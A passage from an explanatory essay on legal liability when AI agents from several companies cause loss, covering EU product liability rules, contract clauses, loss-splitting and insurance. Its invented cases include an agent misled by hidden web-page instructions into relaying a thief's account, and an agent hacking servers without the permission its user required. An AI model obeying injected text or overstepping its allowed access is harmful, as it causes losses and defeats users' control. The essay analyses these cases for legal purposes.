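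The consumer has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. B and C have most of the evidence, so a court can order them to disclose it, and even to compile a new document. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so if the consumer sues only B, national law determines whether C or the model provider must hand over its logs.

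The court must also presume some facts in the consumer's favour, unless the defendant disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The defect | B withholds its record of tool calls |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule, including a duty to keep logs | The defect | The agent keeps no logs although the law requires them |
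| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | The defect | The consumer asks the agent to sort photographs and it deletes them |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | A tool with a known deletion fault was running when the files disappeared |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The explanation depends on the inner workings of B's model |

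The last presumption could matter most for agents, because the consumer would not have to explain how the model works or how its workings make the case harder to prove. The business client has no such presumption for its negligence claim. Herbosch notes that the EU considered a presumption of causation for victims of AI but did not adopt it.

An outsider's crime is also a much weaker defence here. If a criminal exploited a security weakness that made C's tool less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the court cannot reduce C's liability because of the crime. The consumer would still have to prove a defect, or have the court presume one, since even a reasonably secure product can be hacked. The court may reduce compensation if the consumer carelessly failed to install a security update. No contract can remove the consumer's rights under the Directive, so B's disclaimers would not affect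 this claim.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, reported the first steps in October 2025. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were not making progress and that the published drafts already differed meaningfully.

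Delays matter because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the consumer may have to rely on older national law, where software is less certain to count as a product.

The consumer would be worse off in Britain or Singapore. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing how the law treats software. IMDA describes Singapore's product liability rules as narrow and says they don't cover losses caused by AI.

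### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

If California law applied, B could not avoid liability by saying that its agent decided on its own to obey the web page. B could still deny that it owed the client a duty, argue that it had taken reasonable care, or blame the firm for not phoning the supplier. Yao points out that the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers. Srinivasan notes that it also doesn't deal with harm that arises when several companies' systems interact.

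### Can existing law cope with agents that choose other agents?

In August 2026, Solicitors Journal wrote that no court case appeared to deal directly with AI agents, let alone with agents from several companies. The nearest cases are ordinary disputes between businesses, such as *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020), in which the parties sued each other for breach of contract and misrepresentation over an AI-run investment strategy. Scholars therefore have to predict how courts will treat an agent that chooses another company's agent or tool without asking anyone.

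Srinivasan argues that several legal doctrines do not fit such choices. The component-parts doctrine assumes that a manufacturer has selected its product's parts in advance, but B never selected C's tool. An employer's liability depends on someone having authorised the work, but nobody at the firm knew about C. A court could in theory hold several companies liable together, but it would need records of what passed between their agents. Srinivasan wants the law to require these records, along with an identity for each agent traceable to its developer.

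The argument about components is strong, partly because it is unclear whether the EU rules make B responsible for C's tool. The argument about authority matters less in the invented case, because the client can sue the firm over a broken promise without showing that anyone authorised C, and because the law doesn't treat software as an employee. The argument about records is the most persuasive, because without records neither the client nor the firm could show whether C's tool or a web page supplied the false number.

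Herbosch thinks negligence and product liability law would be adequate with some adjustments. Developers should generally be responsible, because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply and can spread the cost through their prices. Users should be responsible when they understand a risk and take it anyway. Herbosch would also treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, for which American law imposes liability without fault.

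This works well for the firm, which understood that payment fraud was a risk and could have prevented it with a phone call. It helps less in choosing between B and C, because Herbosch mainly considers one developer and one user. B could have checked the answer and C could have secured its tool, but only they know the facts that determine which precaution was cheaper. The proposal on training data would help only if the client could trace the agent's obedience to bad data, and even then American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

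Yao proposes that courts examine the log and classify the step that caused the harm. A court would ask whether a human had set a goal, whether the step served that goal, whether the agent had permission, and whether it had crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. If the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor and would usually hold the developer or deployer responsible for failing to restrict it. If the agent substituted a goal of its own, Yao compares it to an employee who has abandoned the job. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

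A hostile instruction makes this classification difficult. B's agent was looking up a supplier, as asked, and reading web pages was a normal way to do it, but when it reported the thief's account, it served the thief's goal. B would call this a bad means to the right goal, while the firm would call it a new goal, and the log might be consistent with either description. Yao's requirement of confirmation before high-risk steps is easier to apply. The ordering agent sent a large payment to a new account without asking anyone, which again suggests that the firm is responsible. Yao focuses on one user and one agent, and accepts that the evidence will become more complicated when agents delegate to each other.

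The UK Taskforce's position is closer to Herbosch's than to Srinivasan's, but it acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. For the business client, existing law seems adequate if the firm can pay. It seems much less adequate if the firm is insolvent or has a valid disclaimer, because the client then has to claim against companies with which it has no contract.

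### Liability with or without fault

IMDA's group compared fault-based and strict liability using an invented case. A woman, Alice, asks a personal assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight. The agent needs her card details, but the company that stores them has taken its service down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before doing anything serious, but she is asleep, so the agent hacks the company's servers without asking. The hack prolongs the shutdown and exposes the data of other people, some of whom become victims of identity theft.

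The victims might recover nothing under a fault-based rule, because the agent's provider may not have had a close enough relationship with them to owe a duty, and every company might have taken reasonable care. Strict liability would let the victims claim from any company in a defined group without proving carelessness, and the companies would argue among themselves afterwards about who should pay.

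Some members of the group worried that strict liability would discourage companies from offering agents, make users less careful, and treat a company that tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that didn't. Others replied that even a careful company chooses to release something it knows to be unpredictable. Both sides have a point, but a strictly liable company still saves money by preventing harm, which weakens the objection about incentives.

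Strict liability would help the client less than it would help Alice's victims, because the client already has a contract and good evidence that the firm was careless. It could also be harsh on C. A hobbyist who published a free lookup tool might owe 200,000 euros after a criminal broke into it, which would probably lead people to publish fewer free tools rather than safer ones.

The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping the amount, or restricting how far along the chain a claim can reach. With a one-step limit, the client could bring a strict liability claim only against the firm. A two-step limit would also allow such claims against B and D, whose businesses involve handling payment details. C would be three steps away, so the client would still have to prove that C was at fault.

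## Dividing the loss among the companies involved

Suppose a court holds the purchasing firm, B and C all liable to the client for the 200,000 euros. It puts 20% of the fault on the firm, which paid a new account without phoning the supplier, and 30% on B, whose agent passed on an unchecked answer. D followed its instructions and bears no fault. The court puts the remaining 50% on C, which left its tool open to tampering, but nobody can find C.

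The client would be unlikely to get such a judgment, since only the firm clearly owed it a duty. If the client did get one, someone would have to bear C's half of the loss, and legal systems differ on who.

### Paying the share of a missing company

Under several liability, also called proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. The firm pays 40,000 euros and B pays 60,000. The client recovers 100,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

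Under joint and several liability, each company owes the client the whole loss, and the client chooses whom to collect from. If the client collects 200,000 from the firm, the firm can claim the other companies' shares from them, which lawyers call recourse or contribution. The firm recovers 60,000 from B and nothing from C, so it bears 140,000.

Some systems instead spread a missing company's share among the rest in proportion to their fault:

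amount borne = total loss × own fault ÷ combined fault of the companies that can pay

The firm then bears 200,000 × 20 ÷ 50 = 80,000 euros, and B bears 120,000.

| Rule | Client loses | Firm bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from the firm | 0 | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from B | 0 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
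| C's share spread in proportion | 0 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

If C could be found and could pay, the firm would end up bearing 40,000 under every rule. C's absence therefore costs the firm nothing under several liability, 40,000 if the court spreads C's share, and 100,000 if the client collects everything from the firm. If the firm expects a 1% chance of such a theft each year, keeping untraceable tools out is worth nothing, 400 euros or 1,000 euros a year to it respectively. (The firm may owe the client the full sum under their contract anyway, in which case it has the stronger incentive whatever the rule.)

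However, B chose C's tool. When the client collects from the firm, B pays 60,000 whether or not anyone can find C, so B has no reason to prefer traceable tools. Spreading C's share costs B an extra 60,000 and the firm an extra 40,000, which gives both a reason to prefer them. Of the three rules, spreading the share probably does the most to keep untraceable agents out.

None of the rules stops B from blaming a company that isn't there to defend itself. If the client has collected from the firm, or if liability is several, B saves 20,000 euros for every ten percentage points of fault it shifts onto C. Being able to trace C is not enough if C has no money, because an insolvent company leaves its share unpaid just as a missing one does.

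The client's own carelessness can matter even more in the United States. Suppose the client had ignored an email warning about the supplier's account, and the court assigned it 10% of the fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts five jurisdictions, including Virginia and Maryland, where a negligence claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Another 45 states would reduce the client's award by 10%, though 33 of them bar a claim entirely once the claimant's share of the fault reaches about half.

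### Recourse against a small software supplier

The European Union's Directive on defective products makes the responsible companies jointly and severally liable to an injured person, and leaves recourse between them largely to national law. The directive doesn't cover the client's financial loss, but it would cover the consumer whose photographs C's tool deleted. If B paid 3,000 euros to have them recovered, it could normally try to reclaim the money from C.

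B loses that right if C was a micro or small enterprise (roughly, under 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in turnover or assets) when it put its software on the market, and B agreed by contract to waive recourse. Small suppliers are therefore not automatically exempt, and the consumer can still sue C directly even if B has waived recourse.

A small developer should ask for the waiver before licensing its software to a larger company. If B's agent found C's tool online, the two companies probably never signed anything, so C would have no protection from B's claim.

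### What a contract can settle in advance

The firm and B can agree in advance on their own way to divide the loss. The main tools are a warranty, which is a promise that a statement is true, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a particular loss.

| Clause | What the firm should ask of B | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of model and version | B uses only the named model and version | A secret switch is a breach, though the firm must still link it to the theft to recover the stolen money |
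| Notice of changes | B announces new models, instructions and tools in advance | The firm can test the agent again or stop using it |
| Audit right | An independent auditor may inspect B's records and rerun its agent | The firm can replay the theft without asking B's permission |
| Log retention | B keeps tool responses and web pages for a fixed period | C's response still exists when the dispute begins |
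| Indemnity | B covers the share of any untraceable tool that its agent chose | C's 100,000 euros moves from the firm to B |
| Cap | B's maximum payment is high enough for the money at risk | The firm can collect on the other promises |

With the indemnity, the firm would pay the client 200,000 euros, recover 160,000 from B and bear 40,000. A low cap on B's liability would prevent most of that recovery. If B charged 500 euros a month and limited its liability to a year's fees, the firm would recover 6,000 euros and bear 194,000, assuming that the cap also covered contribution claims. The firm should therefore negotiate the cap before the other clauses. A separate cap of, say, 250,000 euros for payment errors would be enough here, if B had the money or insurance to pay the claim.

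B may refuse. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) points out that companies that deploy AI often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations. A firm that can't get better terms can still limit what B's agent can affect, for example by never taking bank details from it.

An agent platform or marketplace can put the same clauses into standard terms that every buyer and seller accepts. These terms could require sellers to identify themselves, keep logs and carry insurance, and could cap liability for every sale. But they are a contract, so they bind only those who accept them. The marketplace's rules on logs and identity don't apply to C if C never joined. Similarly, a cap agreed between B and the firm wouldn't normally limit a claim by the client, because the client didn't agree to it.

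### Duties along the supply chain under the EU AI Act

EU law will require some of these agreements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online text of the rule as amended in July 2026, covers what companies in an AI supply chain owe one another. If the firm also used B's general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, a high-risk purpose, it would become the agent's "provider", the company with the main legal duties for the system.

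B would then have to give the firm technical documentation and access for testing, and tell it about known limitations and failures. B can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The firm also needs a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service in the system that sets out the information and help the supplier will provide. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

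The agreement rule doesn't apply to suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* still encourages these suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards.

The duties in Article 25, like the Act's logging duties, start on 2 December 2027 for a recruitment system, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for making changes.

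It is unclear how the agreement rule applies to a tool that an agent finds while working. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the Act refers only to agreements between the provider and its suppliers. If the rule is read literally, the firm would need an agreement with C, which it has never heard of. C, in turn, may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. C might not qualify for the exemption, because free web services are typically not open source.

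Schnurr would let the agreements follow existing contracts, so that the firm deals with B and B deals with its own suppliers. Only companies with a direct contract about the high-risk system would owe the firm anything under the Act, and suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service. A supplier that marketed its product for high-risk work, or knowingly accepted that use in an existing contract, could not use such terms to avoid its duties. The firm could request only what it needed to meet a specific legal duty, and could ask for more information about components that strongly affect the system's risks.

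This is more practical than expecting the firm to sign agreements with companies it doesn't deal with, and it protects small suppliers from having to answer too many questions. But if B's agent picks its tools while it works, B has no contract with C, so information stops at B. Companies that supply such tools would also have a reason to avoid signing contracts. (Schnurr wrote the paper independently, but its series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which supply many AI products.) For high-risk work, the firm can avoid the problem by limiting B's agent to tools on an approved list.

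Article 25 doesn't divide losses. A company that breaks it may have more trouble arguing that it took care, but another firm would still need a contract or a liability rule to recover money from that company.

### Whether insurance would pay

Most older business insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses that AI causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent.

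Insurers have begun to remove it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO business writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. B's agent would easily meet that definition. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of three forms.

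| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the source |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under general liability cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

These exclusions would make little difference to a claim for the missing 200,000 euros, because a general liability policy covers the kinds of harm in the table but not a purely financial loss like the client's. The firm would more likely claim under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for those policies. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, and even to a failure to notice that content came from someone else's AI. A firm whose policy has that clause would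 probably get nothing for the theft.

In July 2026, nobody quoted by Insurance Journal knew how many insurers had adopted the Verisk forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI instead of excluding it. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. In the invented case, an insurer could say that the loss arose from B's agent, and the firm that it arose from an ordinary theft.

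Cyber insurance may not cover the remaining loss. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents raise new questions about that definition. If hidden text on a web page misled B's agent, nobody broke into the firm's systems. If the thief altered C's tool, the break-in happened at a company that the firm's policy may not cover.

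The law firm Fenwick compares this with the history of cyber risk, where insurers first added exclusions and later sold separate cover. Anat Lior, a law professor and insurance consultant quoted by Douglas, doubts that AI will follow the same path. Lior argues that AI has so many uses that insurers may do better to adapt existing policies. The exclusions so far fit Fenwick's account better, but the market could still develop as Lior suggests.

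Some companies are trying to sell the missing cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, *Insurance Business*, 2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised 10 million dollars to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring would give Harbor evidence that ordinary insurers lack. Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed, has founded a company to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally benefits if insurers believe this, but it is plausible, since a firewall would not have stopped the ordering agent from trusting B.

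Before insuring the firm, an underwriter would probably want a list of its agents and their vendors, the payment limits, the contracts and a sample of the logs. The logs also matter after a loss, because an insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the policyholder's right to sue others. Interface describes a similar arrangement in the UK's rules for self-driving vehicles, where the insurer compensates the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. If the theft were handled this way, the client would get its 200,000 euros early and the insurer would seek repayment from B. The insurer would be left with C's share, which would give it a good reason to charge more for systems that allow untraceable tools.

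### A presumption against the coordinating agent's developer

Srinivasan suggests that when agents from several companies combine without human approval, the law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless the developer proves otherwise. The victim would know whom to sue, and the developer could reduce the risk by restricting which agents the coordinating agent can call.

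In the invented case, the firm built the ordering agent, so the presumption would give the client little beyond what its contract already provides. The presumption would be more useful if courts applied it at each handoff. B's agent called C's tool, so B would have to answer for C's part unless it could show that the fault lay elsewhere.

The rule would be harsh on someone who publishes a coordinating agent as free software and can't control what others connect to it. Lawmakers could exempt such developers and apply the presumption to the company that deploys the agent. Haykel describes a narrower version, in which the burden shifts only if the victim shows that the agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. This would be fairer to careful developers, but Haykel acknowledges that clear standards for AI development don't yet exist.

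### Mandatory records at every handoff

Without the handoff records that Srinivasan wants the law to require, percentages like 20, 30 and 50 are little more than guesses, so all the other proposals rely on this one. Yao adds a penalty for missing or selective logs: a court could draw an adverse inference against the company that controlled the logging. If B had lost its copy of C's response, the court might presume that the response was correct and move C's 50% to B. B would then owe 160,000 euros and the firm 40,000, and the client would recover the full loss even under several liability.

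Logging costs money, exposes confidential information and does nothing about a hostile company that ignores the law. It would also burden hobbyists heavily, since they might have to store other companies' data for years. The duty to keep logs should therefore fall on the commercial companies that run agents, which can record what they send to a free tool and what comes back. Open-source developers would need only to publish software that makes such records possible. These records would capture most of the evidence, though not what happened inside C's tool.

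### Liability for admitting an unidentifiable agent

Another option is to make whoever connects an untraceable agent liable for that agent's share. B would bear 160,000 euros and the firm 40,000, as with the indemnity, but the firm wouldn't have to negotiate for this split. The EU has a similar rule for defective products, which makes distributors liable unless they name a responsible company or their own supplier within one month.

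The rule puts the cost on a company that could have refused the connection. Companies would argue about which of them could have refused it, since the firm had allowed B's agent to choose tools. Vendors might also drop free tools made by individuals in favour of those from large companies, even where the free tools are safer. A thief could pass an identity check using a registered company that has no assets. The rule would do less damage if it applied only to agents that can affect payments or other high-stakes actions, and if a sealed identity that a court could open were enough to satisfy it.

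### Protection from suit in return for audits

Two American bills from 2025, which Haykel describes as they stood that August, would instead reward developers for openness. California's SB 813 would let private bodies, chartered by the state's attorney general, certify developers after an audit. Certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, so the client's claim for lost money would be unaffected. The federal RISE Act would protect developers who publish detailed documentation from claims over errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers, who would remain responsible.

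Protecting audited companies from lawsuits might persuade them to reveal problems they would otherwise hide. But auditors paid by developers may compete by being lenient, and an audit can be out of date within weeks. Haykel also doubts that the attorney general would have the expertise to notice. Small developers may be unable to afford an audit, and would then face lawsuits that their larger competitors avoid.

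When a company gains immunity, its share of the loss shifts to someone else. If B were immune from all claims over the theft and C were missing, the client would recover only 40,000 euros under several liability, and the firm would bear all 200,000 under joint liability. Haykel suggests milder versions, such as a cap on damages or immunity only against a developer's own customers. The cap seems better here because B could still owe damages if it chose its tools carelessly.

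### A fund for losses nobody can trace

Haykel also considers funds that pay victims without asking who was at fault, and suggests piloting one for financial agents that make unauthorised payments. A fund could cover only C's missing 100,000 euros. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund similarly pays when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money. The Directive on defective products allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, though only for the kinds of damage it covers.

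Nobody yet has enough data on agent failures to set the contributions accurately, and if joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out. A fund would also weaken the incentive to keep untraceable tools out, because the firm and B would no longer have to pay C's share when C can't be traced. The fund could restore some of that incentive by charging higher contributions to companies that allow such tools, or by reclaiming part of each payment from whoever connected the tool.
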